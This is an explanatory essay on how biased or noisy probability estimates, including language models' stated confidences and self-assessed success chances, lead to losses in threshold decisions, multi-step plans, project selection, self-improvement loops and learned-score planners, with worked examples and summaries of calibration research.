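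If true risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a tenth of all cases fall in this range, and the error costs them 2.5 on average. For a tilt of size *d*, the share of affected cases is *d* and their average cost is L × *d*/2. The expected loss per decision is the product of the two:

L × *d*² / 2 = 50 × 0.10² / 2 = 0.25

Doubling the bias doubles both the number of wrong decisions and the average loss from each, so the total loss quadruples to 1.00. Halving the bias instead would cut the total loss to a quarter of its original value.

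A tilt of 0.10 adds 0.25 to the average cost of a decision, which is a quarter of the benefit of having a model. Protecting every time, without a model, costs 10 per decision. With perfect estimates the user pays 9 on average, 8 for protection and 1 for events in the cases left unprotected, so perfect estimates save 1 per decision.

For a single decision, noise does as much damage on average as a bias of the same size. An error of size *e* causes a loss of L × *e*²/2 whatever its source, and the average of *e*² is the square of the bias plus the variance of the noise. A bias of 0.10 combined with noise that has a standard deviation of 0.10 therefore causes an average loss of 0.50, half from each. Bias does more damage than noise of the same size only when someone combines many estimates and the noise averages out.

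The quadratic formula has limits. One is that a large tilt runs out of cases to affect:

| Size of tilt | Loss if risks are stated too low | Loss if risks are stated too high |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.30 | 2.25 | 1.00 |
| 0.40 | 4.00 | 1.00 |

An upward bias stops doing more harm once it reaches 0.20, because the user then protects every time, whereas a downward bias does more harm as it grows until the user never protects. A large underestimate of risk is therefore much more dangerous than a large overestimate when protection costs little compared with the loss. With a threshold of 0.80, a large overestimate would be much more dangerous.

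The formula also assumes evenly spread risks. If the true risks all lay between 0.15 and 0.35, half of them would be in the affected range, and a downward tilt of 0.10 would cause an average loss of 1.25 per decision instead of 0.25. For small tilts, the general formula is L × *f* × *d*²/2, where *f* is the density of true risks around the threshold (1 in the even case, 5 here). If every true risk is 0.25, the loss no longer grows with the square of the tilt. A downward tilt of 0.04 causes no loss, and any downward tilt above 0.05 causes a loss of 2.5 per decision. The loss can never exceed L × *d*, because a tilt of size *d* cannot change a decision when the true risk is further than *d* from the threshold.

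The formula can be far off, as with the invented Model A, which overestimated ten projects by 20 points on average. If each project costs 60 and returns 100 when it succeeds, the three bad projects that Model A pushed over the manager's threshold lose an expected 20 each, or 6 per project across all ten. The formula predicts a loss of only 2 per project because it doesn't account for half of the projects being exactly 20 points below the threshold.

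### Worse than no model

Medical researchers often compare a risk model with two policies that need no model, treating everyone and treating no one. Their usual measure is net benefit, the share of patients rightly treated minus a penalty for those treated needlessly:

net benefit = share rightly treated − share needlessly treated × *t* / (1 − *t*)

Here *t* is the threshold. When *t* is 0.20, the penalty weight is 0.25, so four needless treatments offset the benefit of one needed treatment. This matches the example above, where needless protection wastes 10 and needed protection saves 40.

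Hoessly (2026) shows in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* that a model beats treating no one exactly when the event rate among cases at or above the threshold is higher than the threshold, and beats treating everyone exactly when the event rate among cases below the threshold is lower than the threshold. With a downward tilt of 0.20, the unprotected cases in the example have true risks from 0 to 0.40, and their average of 0.20 equals the threshold. The model therefore does no better than protecting every time, and with any larger tilt it does worse than protecting every time without a model.

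Hoessly explains that underestimation is most likely to do this kind of damage when the threshold is below the average event rate, and overestimation when the threshold is above it. In the SUPPORT dataset of seriously ill hospital patients, for example, a simple statistical model based only on age and blood pressure did no better than treating everyone when the threshold was between roughly 0.10 and 0.23, because the patients it placed below the threshold had an event rate above it.

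A tilt can pass both checks and still do harm. Mishra, McClelland and colleagues, in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, object to calling miscalibration harmful only when the model does worse than both simple policies. They cite a miscalibrated model that beat both and could still have been substantially better. With the downward tilt of 0.10, the user likewise pays 9.25 per decision, less than the 10 for constant protection but more than the 9 possible with correct estimates. Checking the cases just below the threshold would reveal the problem. About 25% of those with a stated risk between 0.10 and 0.20 would suffer the event, enough to justify protecting all of them.

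### When a tilt is harmless and when it is worst

A bias does no harm if no true risks lie in the range it affects. It also does no harm when the user ranks cases to fill a fixed number of places, provided that the bias keeps them in the same order. An inspector with time for 100 of 200 sites will visit the same 100 if the model overstates every risk by 10 points, or doubles every risk. The bias can do harm if the inspector uses the estimates to decide how many sites to visit, or if it pushes several estimates up to 100%, because the estimates then no longer rank those sites.

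Comparisons between models can be similarly robust. *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models* reports that poor calibration in some groups of patients lowered the models' net benefit but had little effect on the differences between models that were similarly miscalibrated. In that case, a hospital could still pick the better model but would misjudge how much good either would do.

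Ranking does not protect against a bias that differs between groups. Suppose the 200 sites are split equally between two regions with the same even spread of risks, and the model understates only the first region's risks, by 0.10. The inspector will then visit 45 sites in the first region and 55 in the second, instead of the correct 50 in each, so five sites in the second region take the place of five riskier ones in the first.

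With a fixed threshold, a bias that varies between cases can also cause a larger loss than a uniform bias with the same average. In the protection example, if estimates are 0.20 too low in half the cases and unbiased in the rest, they are 0.10 too low on average, but the loss is 0.50 per decision, twice the loss when every estimate is 0.10 too low. If half the estimates are 0.10 too high and half are 0.10 too low, the mean signed error is zero, but the loss is still 0.25 per decision. A company that checks only the average error would miss the extra loss in both cases.

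Bias is also a problem when the decision threshold is in a range where many estimates fall. The small models that Ghosh and colleagues tested gave a confidence of 90 or more in most of their numerical answers. With an automated threshold somewhere in the nineties, a shift of a few points could change the decision on a large share of those answers.

### Regret across all possible decisions

The calculations so far need a known threshold. A company that provides a model to thousands of users doesn't know their thresholds, so theorists have looked for measures that cover every possible user at once. The main idea is swap regret. After the outcomes are known, the user considers rules of the form "whenever I did this, I should have done that instead". Swap regret is how much the best set of these rules would have improved the user's results on average.

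Formally, let *a* be the action taken, *y* the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if not) and U(*a*, *y*) the resulting payoff. A swap rule σ assigns a replacement to each action, which may be the same action. Then:

swap regret = maximum over all σ of the average of [U(σ(*a*), *y*) − U(*a*, *y*)]

With only two actions, swap regret can be zero even when the estimates are tilted. In the protection example with a downward tilt of 0.10, the unprotected cases have an average risk of 0.15, so replacing "do nothing" with "protect" in all of them would make matters worse. Replacing "protect" with "do nothing" would too, so the swap regret is zero. The user could have saved 0.25 per decision only by changing some of the "do nothing" decisions to "protect", namely those with stated risks from 0.10 to 0.20.

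Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, therefore allow a separate replacement for each stated probability. Let *a*\*(*p*) be the best action if the probability really is *p*, and let *r*(*p*) be the rate at which the event happened when the model stated *p*. The loss from miscalibration in one decision task is:

fixed decision loss = average of [U(*a*\*(*r*(*p*)), *y*) − U(*a*\*(*p*), *y*)]

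The fixed decision loss for a task is what the user would gain by replacing every stated probability with the observed rate. Calibration Decision Loss (CDL) is the largest fixed decision loss over all tasks with payoffs between 0 and 1. Hu and Wu prove that CDL also equals the largest swap regret over these tasks, because some of them have a separate action for every probability.

A perfectly calibrated model has a CDL of zero. If an event happens in exactly 30% of the cases where the model stated 30%, each action's average payoff in those cases matches what the user calculated beforehand, so the action that looked best was the best one. The same holds for every other stated probability. But if the event happens in 40% of the cases where the model stated 30%, a user who acts only when the probability is above 35% will not act, even though acting would have had the higher average payoff.

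*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes this as two guarantees, "no surprises" and "no regrets". Bias can break the first without breaking the second. When the true risk is 0.15 and the model states 0.05, a user who does nothing expects to lose 2.5 on average but loses 7.5. The larger loss is an unpleasant surprise, but doing nothing was still the right choice.

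A user can also have no regrets without deciding well. If true risks are spread evenly, a model that always states 50% is perfectly calibrated, and its user protects every time at a cost of 10. The model with the downward tilt of 0.10 causes regret but costs its user only 9.25 on average, because its estimates distinguish safe cases from dangerous ones.

*U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) sets an easier standard. It compares the user's payoff with the payoff from a constant forecast of the average event rate. The U-calibration error is the largest shortfall over all decision tasks with bounded payoffs. A badly calibrated model can have zero U-calibration error. In an example from Hu and Wu, a model gives 25% for events that never happen and 75% for events that always happen, in equal numbers. The user with a threshold of 0.20 protects every time and pays 10, the same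 as with a constant forecast of 50%. Someone who knew how often events followed each forecast would protect only at 75% and pay 5.

Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a forecaster who aims only for a good Brier score cannot protect every user. In the running example, a model with a downward tilt of 0.25, and any negative risks set to zero, has a Brier score of 0.219, which is better than the 0.25 from always stating 50%. But its user loses 10.56 per decision, compared with 10 under the constant forecast.

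### Why ECE is a poor guide to the loss

Expected calibration error (ECE) gives a 10-point error the same weight wherever it falls, even though an error far from the decision threshold does not change the decision. Hu and Wu give the example of a model that states 40% for events that happen 20% of the time and 60% for events that happen 80% of the time. Its ECE is 0.20, but a user with a threshold of 50% makes the right decision every time.

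Hu and Wu prove that ECE limits CDL only loosely:

ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 × ECE

An ECE of 0.10 is compatible with a worst-case loss (CDL) anywhere from 0.01 to 0.20. Two constructions show that both ends of the range are realistic, up to a constant factor. In the first, the model's estimates are evenly spread and all slightly too high. With 10,000 forecasts and an error of one percentage point, the ECE is 0.01 and the CDL is between 0.0001 and 0.0008. The loss again grows with the square of the error, now for the worst possible task. In the second, the event always happens and the model always states 99%. The ECE is again 0.01, but the CDL is at least 0.005, because every estimate is the same and a decision threshold of 99.5% therefore leads to the wrong choice in every case.

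Other measures have the opposite fault and can be tiny when the loss is large. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025) describes a forecaster who says 50.01% on days when it never rains and 49.99% on days when it always does. These forecasts are nearly perfect by a measure called distance to calibration, because they are only 0.01 percentage points away from a constant 50%, which would be perfectly calibrated. But someone who takes an umbrella when the forecast is 50% or more will carry it on every dry day and leave it at home on every wet day.

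A remedy is to add a little random noise to each forecast before acting on it. The umbrella owner then acts almost at random, which is bad but no worse than acting on a constant 50% forecast. Hartline and colleagues prove that, with suitable noise, a distance to calibration of ε guarantees a CDL of at most the order of √ε. This guarantee is weak because of the square root, as a distance of 0.0001 allows a CDL of the order of 0.01. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of guarantee to comparisons with forecasts that are not themselves calibrated.

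### Estimating the loss from a sample

CDL describes the loss that matters, but it may not be possible to estimate it from observed outcomes. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, imagine a perfectly calibrated model whose forecasts can take any value between 1/3 and 2/3. No two forecasts in a sample will be equal, so each can be replaced with the 0 or 1 that followed it, and the apparent regret is at least 1/9 however large the sample. The sample CDL therefore cannot distinguish this perfectly calibrated model from a badly calibrated one.

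Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* that a useful measure must be testable, meaning a finite sample can estimate it, and actionable, meaning a low value guarantees good decisions. ECE is actionable but not testable for continuous forecasts, while distance to calibration is testable but not actionable. Their alternative, Cutoff Calibration Error, sums the signed errors within every interval of stated probabilities, divides each sum by the total number of forecasts, and takes the largest absolute result. The whole probability scale is one of these intervals, so the measure is never smaller than the absolute mean signed error, and a low value rules out a large overall bias.

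The guarantee covers only monotone corrections, which never turn a higher forecast into a lower one. Rossellini and colleagues defend this limit by arguing that nobody would carry an umbrella only when the forecast chance of rain is between 20% and 50%. They prove that, for any threshold, the best monotone correction would save at most twice the Cutoff error, with losses measured in units of L. This bound can be far above the actual loss. In the protection example, a tilt of 0.10 gives a Cutoff error of about 0.10 and a bound of about 10 per decision, while the actual loss is 0.25.

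Gopalan and colleagues worked out more generally for which sets of corrections CDL can be estimated. It can be estimated for monotone corrections and for some that go up and down a limited number of times, but not when every smooth correction is allowed. Undoing a constant tilt is a monotone correction, so an estimate limited to monotone corrections still covers it.

A monotone correction can reduce overconfidence by pulling 80% down to 60% and 20% up to 40%, so Bairaktari and colleagues seem to overstate their objection that such corrections capture only upward or downward bias. Monotone corrections cannot repair a model whose higher forecasts go with lower chances. To cover that case as well, Bairaktari and colleagues leave the corrections unrestricted and change how the user reads the forecast. The user rounds it to a coarse grid and acts on the rounded number, so many cases share the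 same forecast and their outcomes become informative. The regret is then at most four times their new measure, Soft-Binned Calibration Decision Loss (SCDL). Halving the estimation error of SCDL requires roughly four times as many outcomes, compared with eight times for an ECE that groups forecasts in the usual way.

In their simulations with a threshold of 0.35, an ordinary statistical model's SCDL, ECE and Cutoff error all followed its actual regret closely. When they reversed the model's forecasts, the Cutoff error no longer correlated with regret, while SCDL still correlated moderately and ECE strongly. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proposes another measure, rankECE, and argues that it is testable and actionable.

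For language models, the estimation problem depends on the form of the answer. A model that writes whole percentages can give only 101 different forecasts, so each will eventually recur often enough to compare with outcomes. Token probabilities and averages over several answers can take almost any value, so they need rounding or one of the newer measures.

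## Bias in plans: many steps, many options, many projects

A bias too small to move any single estimate across a decision threshold can still spoil a plan that combines many estimates. A planning pipeline may multiply the chances of success at each step, add up expected successes across projects, or pick the option with the highest estimate. Bias and noise have different effects in each case.

### Multiplying the chances of successive steps

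Suppose a plan has ten steps that must all succeed, and each has a 90% chance of success regardless of how the others turn out. The plan's chance of success is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If a model estimates 95% for each step, the product is about 60%, so an error of 5 percentage points per step becomes an error of about 25 points for the plan.

| Steps | Actual chance (90% per step) | Estimated chance (95% per step) |
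|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% |
| 5 | 59% | 77% |
| 10 | 35% | 60% |
| 20 | 12% | 36% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 7.7% |

The gap is widest at 13 steps. After that both figures approach zero, but the ratio between them keeps growing, and at 50 steps the estimate is 15 times the true figure. A manager who accepts any plan with a better than even chance of success should accept plans of at most six such steps, but would accept plans of up to 13 based on the model's estimates.

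Noise distorts the product much less than bias does. If the ten estimates are right on average and their errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 5 points, the product is also right on average and is typically off by about 6 points.

When steps are very reliable, even a one-point error in the estimated success rate per step matters. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calculates that at 99% per step, the chance of getting every step right falls below one half at 69 steps. If the true rate were 98%, that chance would be 25%. The error is small relative to the success rate, but it halves the estimated failure rate from 2% to 1%.

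All these products assume that the steps are independent. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents (models that carry out tasks by operating software), uses the same assumption to explain why agents that pass most checkpoints rarely finish a whole task. An agent with a 95% chance of passing each of twelve checkpoints has only a 54% chance of passing them all. But if steps tend to succeed or fail together, the product is too low. Suppose half of all plans go to a strong team that completes 99% of its steps, and half to a weak team that completes 81%. The average is still 90%, but 51% of ten-step plans succeed instead of 35%. When each of ten steps has a 90% success rate, the plan's success rate can be anywhere from 0% to 90%. It is 0% if exactly one step fails every time, but not always the same one, and 90% if the steps only ever fail together.

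*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 linked tasks that involved sending requests to simulated web services. Multiplying the success rates on the separate tasks predicted 41% success on the 20-task chains, but the models achieved 74%. One likely reason is that a model that handles the early tasks in a simulated environment tends to handle the later ones too. Another is lenient grading, which covers only the final result and the earlier results it depends on. The median successful run made 14 tool calls, so some of the 20 tasks were probably unnecessary. The 33-point gap therefore overstates how much the dependence between tasks helps.

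*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, suggests that agents do worse on long runs than a constant failure rate implies, because they rarely detect and undo an early error. That explains why an early error tends to ruin a run, but not why long runs would be error-free less often than a constant rate implies.

A planner can avoid assuming that steps are independent by asking for each step's probability of success given that all earlier steps have succeeded. If these estimates are right, their product is exactly the plan's probability of success. If they are biased, the bias compounds just as it does under the independence assumption.

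In theory, retries reduce the error that a tilt causes. If software notices every failed step and repeats it once, with the same 90% chance, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the plan 90% of the time. The tilted estimates give 98% for the plan, so the error falls from 25 points to 7. But a retry is often less likely to succeed than the first attempt. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) points out that an agent's failed attempt stays in the text it reads before trying again, which can raise its error rate. If a retry works only half the time, the plan's chance is 60%, and assuming that retries work as well as first attempts causes a larger error than the tilt does.

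Retries also help only when the failure is noticed. If a check misses half of the failed steps, unlimited retries raise a ten-step plan's chance of success only to 58%, because the missed failures pass on to the next step. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) makes the same point in general terms. More retries make a system less likely to run out of attempts, but only better generation or better checking reduces the share of accepted steps that are wrong.

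Checkpoints also limit the money lost when a plan fails. Suppose each of the ten steps costs 6 and the finished plan returns 100. A company that commits all 60 at the start loses 25 on average, although it would expect to break even based on the tilted estimates. If it checks each step and stops paying at the first failure, it spends 39 and loses only 4 on average. But the expected profit based on the tilted estimates is now 12, so the company is more likely to start.

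### Adding up many projects

If a model forecasts 100 projects whose average chance of success is 50%, independent noise of 10 points per forecast shrinks to 10/√100 = 1 point in the average, but an upward bias of 10 points stays at 10 points. With that bias, the forecasts add up to about 60 successes. Only 50 projects will succeed on average, and the company may already have hired staff for the other ten.

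For N forecasts with tilt *b* and independent noise of standard deviation σ, the typical error of the average is:

√(*b*² + σ²/N)

With 10,000 projects, the noise amounts to about 10 successes in the total and the tilt to 1,000.

Noise shrinks this fast only if it is independent from one project to the next. A model that overrates the economy's prospects will overrate a whole batch of projects, even if it has no long-run bias. If a fifth of the noise variance is common to the batch, the noise in the average of 100 forecasts is 4.6 points instead of 1, and adding more projects to the batch cannot bring it below 4.5.

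As with projects, averaging several models removes the errors that differ between them but keeps the error they share. The three models in Spiro's study overestimated the probability of "yes" by 12, 7 and 14 points, so an equal average of their forecasts would have been 11 points too high. That is slightly better than using GPT-4o alone and worse than using Claude Sonnet alone. Averaging would remove the bias completely only if some models' underestimates offset the others' overestimates.

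Agreement between models is also weak evidence that they are right. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) trained small neural networks in groups of five to score robot plans, using the same labels for all five. The networks' error was up to 2.8 times as large as their disagreement suggested, because they had learned the same mistakes. Language models from different companies have less in common, but they still learn from much of the same text.

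### Picking the best of many options

Suppose a company compares ten projects that each have a 50% chance of success and picks the one with the highest estimate. The estimates are unbiased, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen project's estimate will average about 65%. Each estimate is unbiased on its own, but picking the highest favors projects whose chances were overestimated. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name.

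| Equally good options | Average overestimate of the winner, in standard deviations | With noise of 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points |
| 3 | 0.85 | 8 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 points |
| 30 | 2.04 | 20 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 25 points |

The optimizer's curse weakens when the options' true values differ more, because noise then has less effect on which one is chosen. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for three options with evenly spaced true values. With a spacing of one standard deviation of the noise, the overestimate falls from 0.85 to 0.54 and the best option is chosen 73% of the time. With a spacing of two, the overestimate is 0.21 and the best option is chosen 92% of the time. The original paper reported overestimates of 0.22 and 0.05 because of a simulation error, so accounts that rely on it understate the curse.

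The curse does not depend on the normal distribution. Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, a paper on self-driving cars, give a short general proof. The chosen option has at least as high an estimate as the option that is truly best:

true value of chosen + error of chosen ≥ true value of best + error of best

Rearranging gives:

error of chosen − error of best ≥ true value of best − true value of chosen ≥ 0

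Which option is best does not depend on the estimates, so the error in that option's estimate averages zero. The average error in the chosen option's estimate is therefore at least as large as the average value lost by not choosing the best option.

If the model also overestimates every project by 10 points, the winner's estimate averages 75%, of which 10 points come from the tilt and 15 from selection. Because the tilt is the same for every project, it doesn't change their ranking, so a company that must launch exactly one of the ten would choose the same project without it.

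The tilt matters if the company can also choose to launch no project, because the threshold for launching does not move with the estimates. With a threshold of 60%, the company should reject all ten projects. Noise alone leads it to launch one 82% of the time, and adding the tilt raises that to 99.9%.

Random errors also stop canceling across many projects when a company uses the estimates to choose which projects to fund, because it picks mostly projects whose estimates are too high. Suppose 100 projects have true chances of success that vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the estimates again have 10 points of noise. The company funds the 20 projects with the highest estimates. Those estimates average about 70%, so the company expects 14 successes, but the true chances average 60%, which gives 12. If every estimate is also 10 points too high, the company expects 16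 successes and still gets 12.

### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence and combine it with what was known beforehand. In the simplest version, this pulls every estimate towards a prior mean *m*, the average true value of options of this kind:

shrunken estimate = *m* + *w* × (estimate − *m*), where *w* = *s*² / (*s*² + σ²)

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the true values and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. If both are 10 points, *w* is 0.5. Among ten such projects, the one with the highest estimate has an average estimate of 72% and an average true chance of 61%. Shrinking 72% halfway towards the prior mean of 50% gives 61%. If all the options are equally good, *s* and *w* are zero, and the formula gives the prior mean for every option.

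When all estimates are equally noisy, shrinkage keeps their order and affects only the decision whether to go ahead. When some are noisier than others, it can also change which project ranks first. For example, with the same prior, an estimate of 70% with 20 points of noise shrinks to 54%, while an estimate of 66% with 5 points of noise shrinks to 63%, so the second project is the better bet.

Unless the estimates are shrunk toward the average, projects rated around 72% succeed only about 61% of the time, even though the estimates have no overall bias. Shrinkage corrects this, and if the errors are independent, the project with the highest shrunken estimate succeeds as often as predicted, on average.

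Shrinkage can remove part of a tilt, depending on where the prior mean comes from. With a 10-point tilt, the winner's average estimate is 82%. Shrinking it halfway towards the true average of 50% gives 66%, which leaves half of the tilt. If the company shrinks it halfway towards the average of the model's own estimates (60%), the result is 71% and the whole tilt remains. According to *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), one version of Smith and Winkler's method shrinks towards a mixture of these two averages, so it would remove some of the tilt, but less than shrinking towards the true average does.

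Good calibration on past cases doesn't guarantee unbiased estimates for the options a planner selects. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, simulated a programme that assigns refugees to cities, in which no assignment could do better than a random one. The standard method fits a model to past placements, uses it to choose new ones and then estimates the benefit with the same kind of model. In the simulation, it estimated employment gains of around 60%, although the true gain was zero. Bastani and colleagues show that this overestimation can persist even when the model is accurate and calibrated on past data, and when one half of the data is used to choose placements and the other half to evaluate them. Models fitted to the two halves can make the same errors, and errors that were small for past placements can be large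 for the ones the optimiser selects.

Of 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that reported gains from data-driven decisions, 53 evaluated those gains with this kind of method. The gains may be real, but this method cannot confirm them.

*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2023) gives a formula for the optimistic bias that arises when the same data are used to choose a decision and to evaluate it. Subtracting this bias corrects the performance estimate without setting any data aside. In a test on a 40-dimensional investment portfolio, the corrected estimate was close to the true performance, while the uncorrected one was too optimistic. Five-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back a fifth of the data, was too pessimistic.

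### The winner's curse in self-improvement loops

Some language model systems improve themselves by repeated selection. The system proposes new versions of its own instructions, scores each on a small set of test items, and keeps the best one if it beats the current version. The scores come from tests and not from stated probabilities, but selection inflates them in the same way. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give this equation for how far the measured gain of the best candidate exceeds its true gain:

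average overstatement = (1 − *w*) × D × κ + average of *c*

D is the standard deviation of the candidates' measured gains, and *w* is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, as in the shrinkage formula. The factor κ is the expected maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are candidates. Each round of the main experiments has four candidates, so κ is 1.03. The error *c* is the same for all candidates, because the system compares each with the same current version on the same items. This error averages zero if the items are new.

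For example, if real differences between candidates have a standard deviation of 6 points and the noise is 8 points, D is 10, *w* is 0.36, and the overstatement is 6.6 points. With 16 times as many test items, the noise falls to 2 points and the overstatement to 0.7 points.

The equation describes the best candidate before the system decides whether to keep it. Keeping only candidates with a positive measured gain increases the bias when most proposals are harmful. If a proposal really lowers accuracy by 5 points and the noise is also 5 points, the system still keeps it 16% of the time, and when it does, the measured gain averages 7.6 points too high.

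Hu and Tang had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for classifying questions, sorting banking queries and solving school mathematics problems, then tested the rewrites on 600 held-out items. Most rewrites made performance worse. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of rewrites were improvements, depending on the setting.

In Hu and Tang's preregistered main study, the loops' final scores exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 test items and by 1 to 5 points with 256. On the banking queries with 16 items, the loops' scores rose by 12.5 points, while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points, which was within the margin of error. The equation, adjusted for acceptance, matched the average overstatement of changes accepted in the first round (9.0 points predicted and 9.1 observed with 16 items), but it was several points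 off in individual settings.

The equation fits later rounds less well because the loops reuse their test items. The current version won partly by luck on those items, so a new candidate has to beat an inflated score. With 16 items, the measured gains from changes accepted against such a version were 5.2 points too high, while the equation gives 9.7 points for new items. Hu and Tang suggest that this inflation may act as a hidden acceptance threshold, which could block both harmful and useful changes.

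They also derive the best threshold for a single round. If the average proposal changes accuracy by μ and the noise is independent, the system should accept only measured gains above −μ × (noise variance / variance of real effects). If the average proposal lowers accuracy by 5 points, the threshold is 5 points when the two variances are equal and 20 points when the noise has twice the standard deviation of the real effects. Accepting any measured gain is the best rule only if the average proposal leaves accuracy unchanged.

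Over whole runs, however, none of the stricter rules reliably beat this greedy one:

| Rule | Condition for accepting a change | Held-out gain compared with the greedy rule |
|---|---|---|
| McNemar test | The improvement is statistically significant | On question classification, 7.4 points lower for the smaller model and 12.3 for the larger |
| Select, then confirm | The winner on half of the items also wins on the other half | 1.6 points lower (standard error 1.2) |
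| Bayes gate | The shrunken gain is positive, using a prior from a pilot run | 2.1 points lower (standard error 1.1) |

Using the significance test lost most of the available improvement on question classification. The other two differences could be due to chance. Adding test items helped more than stricter rules did on question classification. Going from 16 to 256 items raised the smaller model's real gain there from 13.7 to 24.2 points, but adding items made no clear difference in mathematics.

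The same overstatement appears in GEPA, a widely used tool that improves prompts automatically. With 16 validation items, its scores implied a gain of 38.8 points on question classification, where the real gain was 19.2, and 18.8 points on banking queries, where the real gain was 1.2. This affects anyone who uses the validation score to forecast how the new prompt will perform. It does not cast doubt on GEPA's published results, which come from separate test sets.

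In the runs with 16 items, shrinking each accepted gain removed most of the average overstatement. Errors in individual settings still ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points, because shrinking cannot remove an error that all candidates share. Testing the first and latest versions on 64 items that the loop had never used removed the average bias and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still too large to confirm a gain of a few points, which Hu and Tang estimate would require a few hundred items.

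### Planners that maximise a learned score

A language model that drafts many plans and recommends the one it rates highest is searching for the maximum of its own estimates. Experiments with simulated robots show what can happen when such a search intensifies. They use learned scores instead of stated probabilities, so they show the mechanism but not the size of the effect for a language model.

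In Bakshi and Bose's experiments, a planner learns a plan from demonstrations, then varies it and gives more weight to the variations that a neural network scores highly. The network was trained on 300 choices that people made between pairs of clips, and it predicted further choices with 97% accuracy. The robot arm opened a drawer in 10 of 10 runs when it followed the learned plan, but in none of 20 when the planner searched hard for high scores, and its true performance fell by 76%. The same search improved performance when the scorer was perfect, so the failures came from errors in the network's scores.

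High accuracy on ordinary comparisons did not rule out failure in planning, because the planner needs accurate scores for the plans it generates itself. Another network was right on 88% of held-out comparisons, but its scores for the planner's own proposals had a correlation of only 0.07 with the proposals' true values. Bakshi and Bose prove that if a network's errors vary across the proposals as much as its scores do, no amount of search can guarantee a gain.

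They then limited the search according to how well the network ranked 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals. With the true ranking as the reference, the arm opened the drawer in every run. When the person who had labelled the training clips ranked the pairs instead, it succeeded in only 5 of 10 runs, because the check shared the bias it was meant to detect. (A correction for the many pairs this person had called ties brought the figure back to 10 of 10.)

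*CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) followed a search step by step in a simulated maze. The first 10 steps of optimisation reduced the real distance from the goal, as measured by the model's encoder, from 25.3 to 23.0. After 90 steps, the real distance was 23.4, although the predicted distance had kept falling. The gap between the two nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7. The model could still rank recorded actions moderately well (a rank correlation of 0.41), but its ranking of the results of the long search was no better than chance (−0.03).

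When a model's errors are this large, it can be better not to let it choose. In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated robot arm recorded demonstrations similar to each new task. Executing the plain average of the 30 closest demonstrations solved 127 of 168 tasks, while letting the model choose among the demonstrations solved at most 87. Averaging cancels the differences between demonstrations but keeps any error they share, so it works only if the demonstrations are already roughly right.

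## Agents that act on their own success estimates

When an agent decides for itself whether to attempt a task, the same model estimates the chance of success and makes that decision. If its estimates are too high, it may attempt tasks it should decline. But this bias does no harm if the model also has a higher threshold for acting, or if its choices do not depend on the estimate.

### Nine contracts at a dollar each

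In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered each language model nine short programming contracts in a row. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 if its code passed every test and lost $1 otherwise, so accepting was worthwhile only if its chance of success was above 50%. For each contract, the model could see its earlier choices and results. It wrote down its estimated chance of success, then answered YES or NO to accept or decline.

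The contracts came from two pools, 271 tasks that every tested model had solved and 193 that every one had failed. Nine contracts of two kinds can come in 2⁹ = 512 orders, and Barkan and colleagues ran each order once. (GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later, got slightly different tasks.) Half of all contracts were therefore solvable, and a model that accepted everything would earn nothing on average, the same as one that declined everything. In general:

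average profit per contract = 0.5 × (share of solvable contracts accepted − share of unsolvable contracts accepted)

The most a model could earn was 50 cents per contract. Declining contracts at random would not help, because both shares would fall together.

Every model's average estimate was still above 50% at the ninth contract. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or choices, and its profit stayed close to zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the contracts by the fifth, and its profit rose. Its average estimate fell much less than its acceptance rate, and it became no better at giving higher estimates to the solvable tasks. From the start, it could somewhat distinguish solvable tasks from the others, but it gained little from this while it accepted too many contracts. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the end.

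A model can earn more by raising its threshold for accepting tasks, even if it stays just as overconfident. Suppose half the tasks are solvable, and the model rates its chance of success at 90% on those and 70% on the rest. Its average estimate is 80%, which is 30 points too high. With a threshold of 50%, it accepts every task, and its gains and losses cancel out. With a threshold of 80%, it accepts only the solvable tasks and earns the maximum.

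### Were the choices rational?

Barkan and colleagues conclude from two checks that the models' decisions were approximately rational given their estimates, and that the results were poor because the estimates were too high.

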